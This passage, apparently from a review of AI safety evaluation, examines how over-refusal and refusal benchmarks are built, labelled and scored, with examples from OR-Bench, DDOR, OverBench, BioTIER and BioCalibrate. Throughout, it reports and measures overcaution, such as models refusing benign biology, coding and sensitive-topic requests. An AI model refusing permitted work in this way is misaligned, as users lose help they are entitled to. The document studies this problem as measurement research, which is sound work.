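In another test, a model rewrote only the fragment, for instance by changing "kill" to "terminate". This ended 86% of the refusals on XSTest, averaged over six target models, but only 52% on the OR-Bench hard subset. XSTest's short prompts often contain one word with an obvious double meaning. In the longer OR-Bench prompts, the rest of the wording or the request itself evidently matters too.

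DDOR creates new prompts by giving GPT-4o two fragments from the same sensitive subject and asking for a request that contains both and looks risky but has a harmless purpose. In a test on a Qwen model, two fragments worked better than one or three. The model refused 38% of the finished prompts made with two fragments, 30% of those made with one and 31% of those made with three. With three, only 12% of the candidates passed the safety filter, because adding more fragments made many of them harmful.

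DDOR's filter is an important difference from OR-Bench. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash rate each prompt from 1 (safest) to 5 without seeing any answer to it. DDOR drops a prompt if either model gives it a 5, or if their average rating is below 1.5 or above 3.5. In a test against the majority view of three human experts, the filter wrongly passed only one of 198 harmful prompts. The result is impressive, but all 300 test prompts came from OR-Bench, and Zhou and colleagues report no similar human check of the prompts DDOR generated.

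The filter also discards a prompt as too obviously safe if both raters give it a 1, or if one gives it a 1 and the other a 2. DDOR therefore measures over-refusal on requests that other models rate as at least slightly suspicious. The filter would probably discard a prompt like XSTest's question about where to buy a can of coke, although refusing it is a more embarrassing mistake.

DDOR produces a separate set of roughly 1,000 prompts for each target model. GPT-5 refused 73.1% of its set, and DeepSeek V3.1 refused 38.4% of its own. These rates aren't directly comparable because each set was built from the target model's own weaknesses. A fair comparison would require testing both models on both sets. Unlike the OR-Bench hard subset, DDOR keeps new prompts that the target model answers, so its selection doesn't guarantee a minimum refusal rate.

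This makes DDOR better suited to finding and repairing one model's mistakes than to ranking models. Zhou and colleagues also adapted it to a single field, software engineering, producing 482 prompts for the coding assistant Aider. Running on GPT-5 mini, Aider refused 39.6% of them. Some triggers, such as words about drugs, made little sense in programming requests, so they added a filter for realism. Judging whether a request is realistic would take more specialist knowledge in biology.

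### Predicting refusals with a small classifier

Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, train a small classifier to predict which prompts the target model will refuse, so they don't have to query the target repeatedly. They first record which of 30,000 existing prompts the target refuses. These prompts come from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations used to train assistants, and ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements for research on hate speech.

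Next, a method called integrated gradients estimates how much each word contributed to the classifier's prediction. It moves in small steps from a blank input to the real prompt and adds up each word's effect along the way. Pu and colleagues divide each word's score by its frequency in English so that common words don't dominate. GPT-4o-mini then writes new harmless prompts around the three highest-scoring words. If the classifier predicts a refusal, the new prompt joins the pool and can seed others. No word can serve as a trigger more than 50 times.

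Pu and colleagues repeated this for 25 models and combined the results into OverBench, a set of 450,000 prompts. They measured the final refusal rates on the real models, not the classifiers. Google's Gemma models refused most often, and two Llama 70B models refused least often. Models from the same family tended to react to the same words.

The classifier makes this scale practical, but it also limits which trigger words the benchmark can include. A word that seldom appears in the 30,000 training prompts is unlikely to be selected as a trigger, even if the target model often refuses prompts containing it. The word scores also explain the classifier's decision, which may differ from the target model's. Such scoring methods make mistakes even when applied directly to the target model. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) reports that, on Llama 3.1 8B, integrated gradients had an accuracy of 0.76 in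 identifying the trigger words marked by annotators, while SHAP had an accuracy of 0.82.

The frequency adjustment can greatly raise the scores of rare word fragments. One of the strongest triggers for the Qwen and Gemma models was "ians", which may come from the names of groups of people. That would fit the use of ToxiGen, but "ians" would be a strange starting point for prompts meant to reproduce how users write.

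The labels in OverBench are also less well supported than those in DDOR. Pu and colleagues instruct GPT-4o-mini to keep each prompt harmless, and they mention automatic and manual checks, but they don't report how many prompts failed. Their published human check, on 500 samples, tested whether an answer was a refusal. They note that the benchmark doesn't distinguish justified refusals, and they recommend using it alongside a test of harmful requests.

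OverBench also has a hard subset of 30,000 prompts that at least five of the 25 models refused. The mix of models affects which prompts qualify. Eight of the 25 are Qwen models, so a prompt can qualify even if only Qwen models refuse it. Refusals from GPT models alone are not enough, because there are only two of them. No Claude or Gemini models were included.

Pu and colleagues argue that fixed benchmarks go out of date and that evaluators should regenerate prompts as models change. Fixed sets may last longer than this suggests, since GPT-5 refused 66.2% of OR-Bench's hard prompts in Zhou and colleagues' tests, although some of those refusals may have been correct. Regenerating prompts also makes model versions harder to compare, because a higher refusal rate could come from a change in the model or in the prompts. Evaluators who regenerate prompts should probably keep running some old ones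 as well.

Both trigger-based designs measure over-refusal, mainly the kind caused by wording. They do not show whether a model would notice dangerous requests that contain no alarming words, such as BioTIER's prompts about laboratory paperwork.

### Developers' own request sets

AI developers also run refusal tests before releasing a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports separate results for harmful and benign requests sent as single messages. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests about sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable responses to harmful ones somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Anthropic ran these tests on Mythos 5.1, which is available only to vetted users. Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model, has extra filters that Anthropic expects to block some benign cybersecurity requests.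 The over-refusal result doesn't include requests blocked by these filters.

Anthropic's test sets are much larger than the expert-written biology sets. *Section 8*, an online summary of the company's results for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, lists 5,000 prompts per category for the standard tests and 1,000 for a harder version. Writing that many by hand would be expensive, so language models may well have helped. But these numbers don't show whether people or models wrote the prompts, or how anyone checked the labels.

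It would also help to know how Anthropic chose the harder prompts. Its February 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 describes higher-difficulty safeguard tests as new. If a developer picks hard prompts because its earlier models handled them badly, the results will have the same kind of bias as OR-Bench's hard subset. The harder prompts weren't obviously harder for Mythos Preview, which responded harmlessly to 99.1% of them and 97.8% of the standard harmful requests. Most of its failures on the standard test were in a new category covering illegal and controlled substances, so the two sets may differ in subject as much as in difficulty.

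Refusal rates on benign requests can depend heavily on the prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 0.41% of Anthropic's benign requests, according to the same summary, but 23.7% of the prompts that BioTIER's experts said it should answer. Some of that gap could come from filters on the route SecureBio used to access the model, but much of it probably comes from the questions themselves, especially those in BioTIER's close-to-boundary themes. A developer could truthfully report almost no over-refusal on a broad set of sensitive topics while biologists found that the same model often refused to help with their work.

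## What goes wrong when the authors are not domain experts

Labelling a biology question "answer" is a policy choice, but it also requires a factual judgement that a good answer would not help anyone do serious harm. Authors who don't know the field have to judge this from signs such as how dangerous the topic sounds or how a language model rates it. Their mistakes tend to follow patterns, and a few per cent of wrong labels can be enough to rank two models in the wrong order.

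### Rating risk by reputation

Non-experts often mistake the most famous topics for the most dangerous. People learn from news reports and films which diseases to fear, but not which pathogens someone could realistically obtain, grow and spread. An author who relies on reputation may label mild questions about a notorious virus "refuse" and overlook a dangerous but obscure one.

Kumar (2026), in *BioCalibrate*, argues that AI models make the same mistake. Kumar, an independent AI researcher, built this benchmark at a hackathon in April 2026 and ran it on eight models. It has 169 pairs of queries, each with a harmful query and a harmless one on the same topic. On a scale from 0 (full answer) to 1 (full refusal), the models' average score was about 0.10 higher on the most feared topics than on those with the highest practical risk.

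The claim is plausible, but this is weak evidence for it. The result depends on Kumar's own risk scores, which put influenza A at 0.90 and Ebola at 0.20. Kumar derived them from published work on how feasible an attack would be, and acknowledges that no expert panel checked them. Changing a few scores could shrink or reverse the difference. Kumar also gave each pathogen a single score regardless of the request, although asking how a virus spreads is less risky than asking how to alter it.

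The confidence interval for the difference, 0.03 to 0.17, is probably too narrow as well. It treats the 304 results as independent, but they come from only 38 queries, each put to eight models. For each model separately, the interval includes zero, and for Gemma 3 27B the difference was slightly in the opposite direction.

### Requests that make no technical sense

A non-expert may also write or approve a request that no specialist would make, such as applying a technique to an organism it doesn't work on. If the author labels it "refuse", the benchmark records a safety failure when a model answers, even though the answer reveals nothing dangerous. If the author labels it "answer", a model may sensibly reply that the procedure is impossible, and the scorer has to decide whether that counts as a refusal.

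Language models write such requests too. Kumar started with 30 hand-written seed queries and had DeepSeek-V3 write six variants of each. A second model, Qwen3-235B, checked 176 variants and accepted 142 (80.7%). It rejected the others because the risk level was wrong, the two halves of a pair didn't match, or the science was inaccurate. The 142 accepted variants and 27 hand-written pairs add up to the benchmark's 169 pairs, so DeepSeek-V3 apparently wrote about five in six. The acceptance rate doesn't show how many errors Qwen3-235B missed, and the paper describes no expert review of the accepted variants.

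*ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim et al., 2026) used GPT-4o to write harmful prompts around technical terms from finance, medicine and law, to train and test a safety filter. One of the medical examples asks how to give patients a nutrient solution by a route it isn't made for. The "harmful" label is defensible, since the procedure could injure someone, but the request reads more like two encyclopedia entries joined together than like anything a clinician or a malicious user would ask.

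Generators can make prompts more coherent without making them technically sound. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, combined trigger phrases only within the same sensitive subject, because combining unrelated phrases produced nonsense. This makes prompts easier to read, but a readable prompt can still describe an impossible procedure.

### Alarming words and quiet hazards

Non-experts often judge how dangerous a prompt is by its vocabulary, because anyone can recognise an alarming word. *CLINIC* (2025), a benchmark for medical language models, has a model write safe questions containing words such as "kill", "bleed" and "overdose". Its instructions suggest figurative uses and harmless targets, such as killing bacteria. They also suggest asking for the definition of a painkiller's lethal dose, which is routine for a pharmacist but may be a warning sign from somebody in distress. A set like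 this can show whether a model overreacts to certain words, but it is less useful for testing whether the model can identify dangerous medical information.

The opposite mistake is to miss a hazard because the words sound harmless. Choi and colleagues give the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the request could be for help misleading investors, but someone who doesn't know the term would see nothing wrong with it.

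Automatic filters can miss such requests too. Choi and colleagues tested four moderation tools on their specialist prompts and scored them on F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Three of the tools, including OpenAI's, scored below 1%, and Microsoft's Azure tool scored 14.1%. OpenAI's tool scored 79% on a general set of harmful content. Jargon only partly explains the gap, because OpenAI's tool has no category for illegal or unethical activities, as Cui and colleagues point out. WildGuard, a filter built on a language model, scored 84.4% on the specialist prompts.

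Some filters even caught more of the harmful prompts after the researchers had reworded them with jailbreaks, which are meant to get a request past a safeguard. Choi and colleagues suggest that these filters were detecting the jailbreak wording, not the meaning of the original requests.

Hazards like these are hard for a non-expert to include. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), which presents a benchmark of high-risk medical questions, lists toxicology, drug contraindications and the risks of anaesthesia among the subjects its authors had to know. The theme that most models missed in BioTIER may be a similar case in biology. Rechecking the labels cannot reveal such an omission, because every label in the set could be correct.

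### Putting the boundary in the wrong place

Even an author who knows which topics are risky has to decide how much detail is too much. Kumar sorted the BioCalibrate queries into four levels and set an expected refusal rate for each: 0% for general biology, at most 5% for standard dual-use methods, about 80% for modifying pathogens, and 100% for weaponization. To set these rates, Kumar drew on OpenAI's classification of biological threats and a refusal policy published with the Virology Capabilities Test, an expert-written exam.

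The 80% refusal target doesn't identify which fifth of the queries a model should answer, so a model could hit the target exactly while refusing the wrong ones. The level with this target contains 159 of the 338 queries, so almost half the queries in the benchmark have no definite label.

At the top level, the strictest model refused only 28% of the queries and the most permissive refused 2%. Kumar takes this as evidence that safeguards are failing across the industry. But Kumar describes the queries as textbook-level and based on published sources, so a panel of biologists might have labelled some of them "answer". Part of the failure is probably real. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 13% of these queries and also did badly on BioTIER, where Marshall and colleagues found it refused 28.1% of the "refuse" prompts. The pattern-matching scorer adds uncertainty.

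BioCalibrate is best treated as a pilot. Kumar made it in a few days and lists several of these limits in the paper. It shows that one person can quickly build a biology refusal test with machine-written prompts, but until specialists have reviewed the labels, its refusal rates are weak evidence of how well a model's safeguards work.

Authors can also be too cautious. ExpGuard labels as harmful a question about arbitrage betting, which means exploiting differences in odds between bookmakers, although according to the explanation the practice isn't always illegal. Cui and colleagues, by contrast, consider it safe to ask for controversial ways to get rich quickly, and they criticise hired workers for disagreeing. A model that handled both questions consistently could lose a point on one of the two benchmarks.

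### Checkers with the same gaps

A checker can catch an author's error only if the checker knows something the author doesn't. In BioCalibrate, the model that checked the variants was also one of the eight models tested. *Omni-UBench* (2026), a benchmark for safety filters, calls its checkers "expert annotators", but all four are general-purpose language models.

Cui and colleagues tested whether people would label prompts more accurately than the panel of three judge models. Three hired workers, one of the paper's authors and the panel each labelled the same 100 prompts. The majority of these five votes, with the panel casting one, counted as the correct answer. By this standard the author was right 94% of the time, the panel 93%, and the workers between 71% and 78%. Cui and colleagues conclude that the task needs specialist knowledge, which language models have and the workers lacked.

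The voting rule favoured the author and the panel, because whenever those two agreed, only all three workers together could outvote them. Another result from the same paper suggests that the workers' scores may reflect a lack of practice with the guidelines more than a lack of specialist knowledge. Cui and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 1,200 prompts with labels they had audited, and it then scored 83% on the workers' task. The model is unlikely to have learned much about finance or chemistry from 1,200 labels. It more probably learned how the guidelines separate one label from another.

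Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each mislabel 10% of prompts and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they all mislabel the same prompts because they misunderstand the same technical terms, the vote is still wrong 10% of the time.

The hired workers' errors seem to have been independent. Cui and colleagues report 43% agreement among them. If this means that all three gave the same label, independent errors at their levels of accuracy would produce almost exactly that figure.

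*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful election-related posts, found that language models agreed with each other more than human annotators did, and treats this as a sign of reliable labelling. It could be, but models trained on similar text may also agree because they share misconceptions. Choi and colleagues used models from three different developers as judges to reduce this risk.

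### What wrong labels do to the scores

Suppose an evaluator measures over-refusal on prompts labelled "answer", but a share *m* of them is actually harmful. If a model refuses harmless prompts at rate *b* and harmful ones at rate *h*, the measured over-refusal rate is

(1 − *m*)*b* + *mh*.

Take two models and a set in which 3% of the "answer" prompts are harmful:

| Model | Refuses harmless prompts (*b*) | Refuses harmful prompts (*h*) | Measured over-refusal |
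|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 95% | 0.97 × 2% + 0.03 × 95% = 4.8% |
| B | 4% | 10% | 0.97 × 4% + 0.03 × 10% = 4.2% |

Model A makes half as many mistakes on harmless prompts and catches nearly all the harmful ones, but it ranks below model B.

Wrong labels add *m*(*h* − *b*) to a model's score, which most penalizes the models that are best at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. In this example, the models' ranking reverses once more than 2.3% of the labels are wrong. Adding prompts of the same quality doesn't reduce this error. It is as large with 80,000 prompts as with 800, but the larger set gives a narrower confidence interval around the wrong number.

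The problem gets worse as models improve. Anthropic reported a rate of 0.41% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If a model had that true rate and an *h* of 95%, mislabelling 1% of the prompts would raise its measured rate to about 1.4%, more than three times the true rate.

Errors among the "refuse" prompts have a similar effect. If 6% of them are harmless, a model that makes no mistakes will refuse only 94% and fail a 95% threshold.

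These formulas also show why it matters that non-experts' errors follow patterns. If the labels depend on alarming words, a model that refuses whenever it sees those words will match every label and outscore a model that understands the subject.

### The dispute over OR-Bench's labels

The number of wrong "answer" labels in OR-Bench is disputed. Cui and colleagues had two "independent experts" label all 1,319 prompts in the hard subset, and 38 (2.9%) were flagged by at least one expert. After a further review, the team decided that most of the 38 were difficult but not unsafe, and that about nine (0.7% of the subset) were debatable. One of the nine was about legal ways to bypass customs procedures, which some models took as a question about trusted-traveller programmes. Cui and colleagues kept the debatable prompts, partly because these might lead to useful discussion.

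They also report that the two experts agreed on more than 97% of the prompts, but this is weak evidence that they flagged the same ones. Because the experts flagged only 38 prompts between them, they would have agreed on 97.1% even if they had never flagged the same prompt. If the actual agreement was close to that minimum, each expert missed most of what the other flagged, and a third expert might have found more.

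Zhou and colleagues report finding many mislabelled prompts, including one that asks how to disguise illicit funds in financial records. They had three "independent experts" label 150 prompts from the hard subset and 150 from OR-Bench's toxic set. Their published error rates imply that these experts judged 56 of the 150 hard prompts harmful, or 37%. Sampling error could change that by about eight points either way, far too little to explain the gap between 37% and 2.9%.

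They blame the step in which Mistral 7B answers a prompt and the judges assess its answer. They overstate this by saying the final decisions rely solely on Mistral's output, since prompts that passed the first vote never reached this step. But they are right that a safe answer is poor evidence of a safe prompt. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), labels on prompts matched labels on the resulting exchanges in only 57% to 63% of 1,050 cases, depending on who did the labelling.

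The two groups of experts may also have been judging different things. Cui and colleagues define over-refusal as declining a prompt when a safe and helpful answer is possible, and they cite guidelines in which developers tell models to assume good intentions. A model could perhaps give a safe and helpful answer to the question about illicit funds by explaining what auditors look for. Zhou and colleagues asked whether the request itself was harmful.

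GPT-4o's refusal rates offer a partial check on the 37% figure. It refused 85% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts but only 6.7% of the hard subset. If 37% of the hard subset were as clearly harmful as the toxic prompts, GPT-4o should have refused at least 31% of it. So either the true share is lower or the disputed prompts are much less blatant than the toxic ones. The check isn't conclusive because GPT-4 Turbo was one of the judges that approved the prompts, and GPT-4o may fail to recognise the same harmful prompts.

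*Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) reports that, in the internal representations of two other models, the hard subset lies closer to harmful prompts than the full set does. Both sides would expect this result, so it doesn't settle the disagreement either. If a model mistakes a harmless prompt for a harmful one, its internal representation of that prompt should also resemble those of harmful prompts.

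Neither paper says what its experts were expert in. If Cui and colleagues again meant people who know the labelling guidelines well, those people may not know which ways of getting through customs faster are legal, or which accounting methods criminals use to hide money. A customs lawyer or a financial-crime investigator would be more likely to know.

### How often reviewers change the labels

Few studies measure how often specialists overturn labels from laypeople or machines, and the results depend heavily on which prompts the reviewers see. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose difficult prompts. They trained a classifier on part of WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, and selected prompts that it rated 35% to 65% likely to be harmful. Human annotators then labelled 1,275 of these and agreed with the original labels on 72%. About 15% of the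 prompts went from safe to harmful, and about 12% went from harmful to safe.

If roughly half of these prompts were originally labelled safe, about 30% of the "safe" labels changed, which is close to what Zhou and colleagues found in OR-Bench's hard subset. Not every change corrected a mistake, however. The annotators' agreement with one another was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55. (Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree.)

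Specialists changed far fewer labels in ExpGuard. Several of its authors had worked in banking, and they reviewed the finance labels that three language models had assigned. Agreement between the models' labels and the reviewers' was high for prompts, with a kappa of 0.89. If harmful and harmless prompts were about equally common, the reviewers changed roughly one prompt label in eighteen.

This result probably makes the machine labels look more accurate than they are. The reviewers were correcting existing labels, so they may have accepted doubtful ones that they would not have chosen themselves. The researchers had also already removed prompts when the three models disagreed about the type of harm, or when their label contradicted the generator's target, which left mostly clear cases. Even so, an error rate of one in eighteen is more than twice the rate needed to reverse the order of models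 A and B. The review corrected such errors in finance, but no specialist checked the medical and legal labels.

Cheng and colleagues had people check 200 image-generation prompts that Gemini had labelled unsafe, and the reviewers judged 4.5% of them safe. These studies suggest that machine labels are fairly reliable for clear cases and much less reliable near the boundary between safe and unsafe, where refusal benchmarks get most of their information. None of the studies includes a comparable test in chemistry or computer security.

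### When non-experts can do the job

Any fluent speaker can label many prompts without specialist knowledge, including most of XSTest and many questions about harassment, burglary or lost house keys.

For technical subjects, authors can rely on databases for expertise they lack, as RefusalBench does for its risk levels, and anyone can then reproduce the labels. Choi and colleagues used Wikipedia to find jargon they might not have known, and ended up with 2,646 terms. But they also had GPT-4o discard terms that seemed irrelevant to harm, so it could have discarded hazards it failed to recognise.

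Language models also know far more than they did when Cui and colleagues chose their judges. Kumar cites a result in which frontier models scored at the 94th percentile of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Models that know this much should write fewer incoherent requests and miss less jargon. It is less clear that they can judge which information would make an attack easier, because the test doesn't measure that.

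Specialists can also review a sample instead of the whole set. *TAF-MED* (2026), a study of how models respond to people who plan to treat themselves, is a good example. Two physicians labelled 400 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the automated labels, the model names or each other's first decisions. The physicians were judging the models' answers, but the same procedure would work for prompts.

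A specialist has to check a fairly large random sample of the prompts. If they find no errors in 100 prompts, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, which is enough to reverse the order of models A and B. If they find none in 300, it could still be as high as about 1%. Checking a sample also can't reveal a hazard that the authors never thought to include.

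## How the scoring of answers affects the comparison

Even when every label is right, a refusal rate depends on how the evaluator scores the answers. SecureBio and the Beam team both used BioTIER, but their results for GPT-oss 120B differed by 14 points. If either had used a synthetic set instead, the gap would have looked like a difference between the prompts.

Two prompt sets therefore need the same scorer. Adjusting for different scorers afterwards is hard, because a change of scorer doesn't move every result by the same amount. In RefusalBench, Weidener and colleagues got an overall refusal rate of 30.2% when they counted direct refusals and deflections. Adding empty and off-topic replies raised it to 31.5%, and adding partial answers raised it to 47.3%. A rule that counted partial answers raised the rate by 18 points on benign prompts, from 20.0% to 38.0%, but by only 13.5 points on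 dual-use prompts.

The order of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.997 between the strictest and widest counts (1 means an identical order). A mismatch between scorers can therefore make estimated refusal rates badly wrong but barely change the ranking, at least when the models differ as widely as these did.

### Replies between a refusal and an answer

The three biology benchmarks treat partial refusals differently. BioCalibrate scores each reply from 0 (full answer) to 1 (full refusal), while the other two count refusals.

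| Reply | Marshall and colleagues (BioTIER) | Weidener and colleagues (RefusalBench, strict rate) | Kumar (BioCalibrate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The substance, with warnings | Answer | Answer | 0.25 |
| Part of the substance | Answer | Answer, recorded separately as partial | No separate class |
| General background instead of the substance | Refusal | Refusal | 0.75 |
| Nothing at all | Refusal, unless the model's reasoning is readable and contains the substance | Not counted as a refusal | Probably 0, the default when no pattern matches |
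| A block by the developer's filter | Refusal | Refusal | No stated rule |

A model that gives the requested information every time but always adds a safety warning would have a refusal rate of 0% on BioTIER and an average score of 0.25 on BioCalibrate. A model that flatly refuses a quarter of the prompts and answers the rest without comment would also average 0.25 on BioCalibrate.

Written rulings help with replies that are hard to classify. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gave its judge model six such rulings for labeling several thousand replies. A disclaimer followed by the requested content counts as compliance, and a reply on the right topic without the usable specifics counts as a refusal. If a model responds to a vague but harmless prompt by asking for missing information, the reply is labeled "ambiguous", a third class. Replies to synthetic prompts might fall into this class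 more often if the generator leaves out details that a real user would supply.

The methods section of the RefusalBench paper includes empty replies in the main refusal rate and leaves out deflections, while the results section does the reverse. This discrepancy makes little difference in that paper because both are rare, but it could matter for a model that often gives empty replies.

How an evaluator scores filter blocks can decide the whole result. Weidener and colleagues also ran 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse. All four Anthropic models refused every time, always through a filter block. An evaluator who discarded blocked requests as technical errors would have had no Anthropic results on these prompts.

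A refusal scorer also doesn't distinguish useless answers from useful ones. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, asked 32 models to design toxin-like proteins and checked the resulting sequences with prediction software. GPT-5.2 refused 42.3% of the requests and DeepSeek-V3 refused none, yet about 24% of requests to each produced a sequence that the software rated as plausible and toxic. Other models refused almost nothing but rarely produced a plausible protein. A refusal rate can still be a valid measure of willingness, but two prompt sets could produce the same rate and differ in how much dangerous help the models gave.

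### Crossing five prompt sets with five scorers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the effect of the scorer (the judge model together with its instructions, scale and threshold) from the effect of the prompts. They took five safety benchmarks whose harm categories all come from AI providers' usage policies and scored each benchmark's prompts with all five scorers, making 25 combinations.

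The comparison covered 13 open models: four standard ones, three "abliterated" ones, altered to remove refusals, and six that third parties had trained further, some for finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers assessed that same answer. Differences between scorers on a prompt set therefore can't come from random variation in the answers.

The outcome was the share of answers scored as unsafe. The median standard deviation in this share was 0.155 when only the scorer changed and 0.099 when only the prompts changed. The scorer mattered more for eight of the 13 models, but the authors call the comparison suggestive because the sample is small.

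The ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which counts almost any attempt at an answer as unsafe, barely distinguished between models. It gave an unsafe rate of 0.974 on its own benchmark's prompts, while the other four scorers gave about 0.45, 0.35, 0.29 and 0.12 on the same answers. Anyone who compared the published ForbiddenQuestions rate with another benchmark's might have concluded that the ForbiddenQuestions prompts were unusually good at provoking harmful answers, when most of the difference came from the scorer. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left this scorer out when they ranked the models.

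The JailbreakBench scorer, which requires specific harmful details, gave the steadiest rates across prompt sets, with an average standard deviation of 0.056. The StrongREJECT and HarmEval scorers averaged about 0.14. The authors credit strict thresholds and explicit rubrics for the steadier rates. Part of the reason may be that a strict scorer gives low rates, which have less room to vary.

The prompts also affected how far scorers disagreed. The spread between scorers was widest on HarmEval's prompts, at 0.197, compared with about 0.11 on StrongREJECT's and JailbreakBench's. HarmEval's creators used a toxicity classifier to select highly toxic wording, while the creators of the other two sets favoured requests with specific, achievable answers. Synthetic sets that select prompts for alarming words might also lead scorers to disagree more, because such prompts can draw vague replies that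 are hard to classify.

The safest and least safe models ranked in roughly the same places whichever combination of prompts and scorer was used. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two of the abliterated models were always among the four least safe. The models in between moved much more. One finance model moved across nine positions, and another finance model and a medical model each moved across six. These shifts reflect changes in the prompts as well as the scorers.

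Agreement also depended on the category of harm. For each category, Khan and Hadfield-Menell calculated how similarly different benchmarks ranked the models. They compared this with how similar a single benchmark's ranking for that category was to its rankings for other categories.

| Harm category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
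| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Benchmarks agreed well on fraud but poorly on privacy. The authors suggest this is because fraud is easier to define in concrete terms. They found that many of the prompts that most divided the scorers asked how something harmful works, such as how surveillance cameras can expose private information. Some scorers penalised any real explanation, while others penalised only usable instructions. Categories with the same name may also contain different kinds of request, so differences between scorers may not account for all of the disagreement.

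Biology questions often have this difficulty, since an explanation of how a virus enters cells can be both textbook material and a first step towards altering the virus. But none of the ten categories covers biology, so it isn't clear whether its results would be closer to those for fraud or those for privacy.

### Refusals are easier to score than harm

The crossed study measured unsafe answers, and other work suggests that scorers agree more about refusals. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) had two judge models score 21 open models on four benchmarks. The judges' measurements had a correlation of 0.990 for over-refusal rates but only 0.356 for harmful compliance rates. The judges disagreed mainly about answers with partial disclaimers or indirect help.

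*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) also reports that the choice of judge affected the measured rate of unsafe answers more than the rate of refusals. In a pilot, replacing one judge with another raised the unsafe rate from 6.4% to 17.4%, because the second judge marked as unsafe nearly every answer the first had, plus 266 more. The two judges' disagreements about refusals almost cancelled out, with 25 in one direction and 24 in the other. In a separate check, all three judges agreed about refusal on at least 97.7% of answers.

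Even the same judge model can give different results when an evaluator rewords its instructions. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the version. Models near the middle of the ranking often swapped places.

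Most of that instability came from copyright, where the rate moved by up to 39.6 points, compared with at most 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests. The smaller change is encouraging for biology benchmarks, but the average harmful rate for chemical and biological requests was only 5.5%, so 4.3 points is large relative to it.

To test whether a synthetic prompt set reproduces an expert-written set's refusal rate, an evaluator should have the judge decide whether each reply contains what the user requested, and separately measure how harmful the reply is.

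### Two ways to score biology answers

Marshall and colleagues count a BioTIER reply as a refusal if the developer's system reports a refusal or a filter block. Otherwise, three small models from different developers (GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) read the question and the reply, and their majority vote decides whether the reply contains the substance of what was requested. A model's refusal rate is the average over its ten runs of each prompt.

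Kumar used more than 35 text patterns to sort BioCalibrate replies into four classes: full refusal, hedged refusal, safe completion and full compliance. Pattern matching takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it can miss refusals with unexpected wording. Kumar compared the patterns with a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, on 160 replies, and the two agreed on 112 (70%).

Some of that agreement would have occurred by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

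κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two scorers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each class. Kumar reports a kappa of 0.571, which implies a chance agreement of about 30%:

(0.70 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.571

The patterns therefore achieved a little over half of the possible improvement over chance. Some of the 48 disagreements may have been between neighbouring classes, which would matter less than confusing a refusal with an answer.

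Raw agreement can be high by chance when one class is much more common than the other. If two scorers each label a random 5% of replies as refusals, they will agree on 90.5% of replies but have a kappa of zero. BioTIER's judges reached consensus on about 96% of the answers they graded, but without a kappa it is hard to tell how much of that consensus came from easy cases. Most models answer nearly all of the harmless prompts, so even mediocre scorers should agree often on those.

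The BioCalibrate paper gives conflicting accounts of the direction of its scorer's errors. According to the main text, the scorer's patterns rated models more favorably than the judge did in 43 of the 48 disagreements, so the refusal rate on dangerous requests would be even lower under the judge. According to the appendix, the patterns undercount refusals, which would make the models look worse than they are. The strictest model's 28% refusal rate on weaponization queries could therefore be too high or too low.

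Phrase matching can work well when refusals are formulaic. Weidener and colleagues compared a phrase-matching scorer with their panel of judge models on 150 replies and got a kappa of 0.941. The two disagreed on four replies, all hedged refusals that the phrase matcher missed. Phrase matching did less well in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), which compared scorers with human labels on replies to XSTest prompts. On replies where the human annotators agreed, phrase matching had a kappa of 0.80 with their labels, and the WildGuard classifier had 0.93.

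People disagree about the hard cases too. In the same study, pairs of annotators agreed on 89.7% to 95.3% of the replies, and their disagreements were mostly about partial answers. A better judge model won't settle those cases unless the evaluator first decides how to count them.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

An evaluator comparing an expert set with a synthetic one should keep everything except the prompts the same. For the scorer, this includes the judge model's version, the exact wording of its instructions, and the rules for empty and blocked replies. Saving the answers lets the evaluator rescore both sets later with a different judge.

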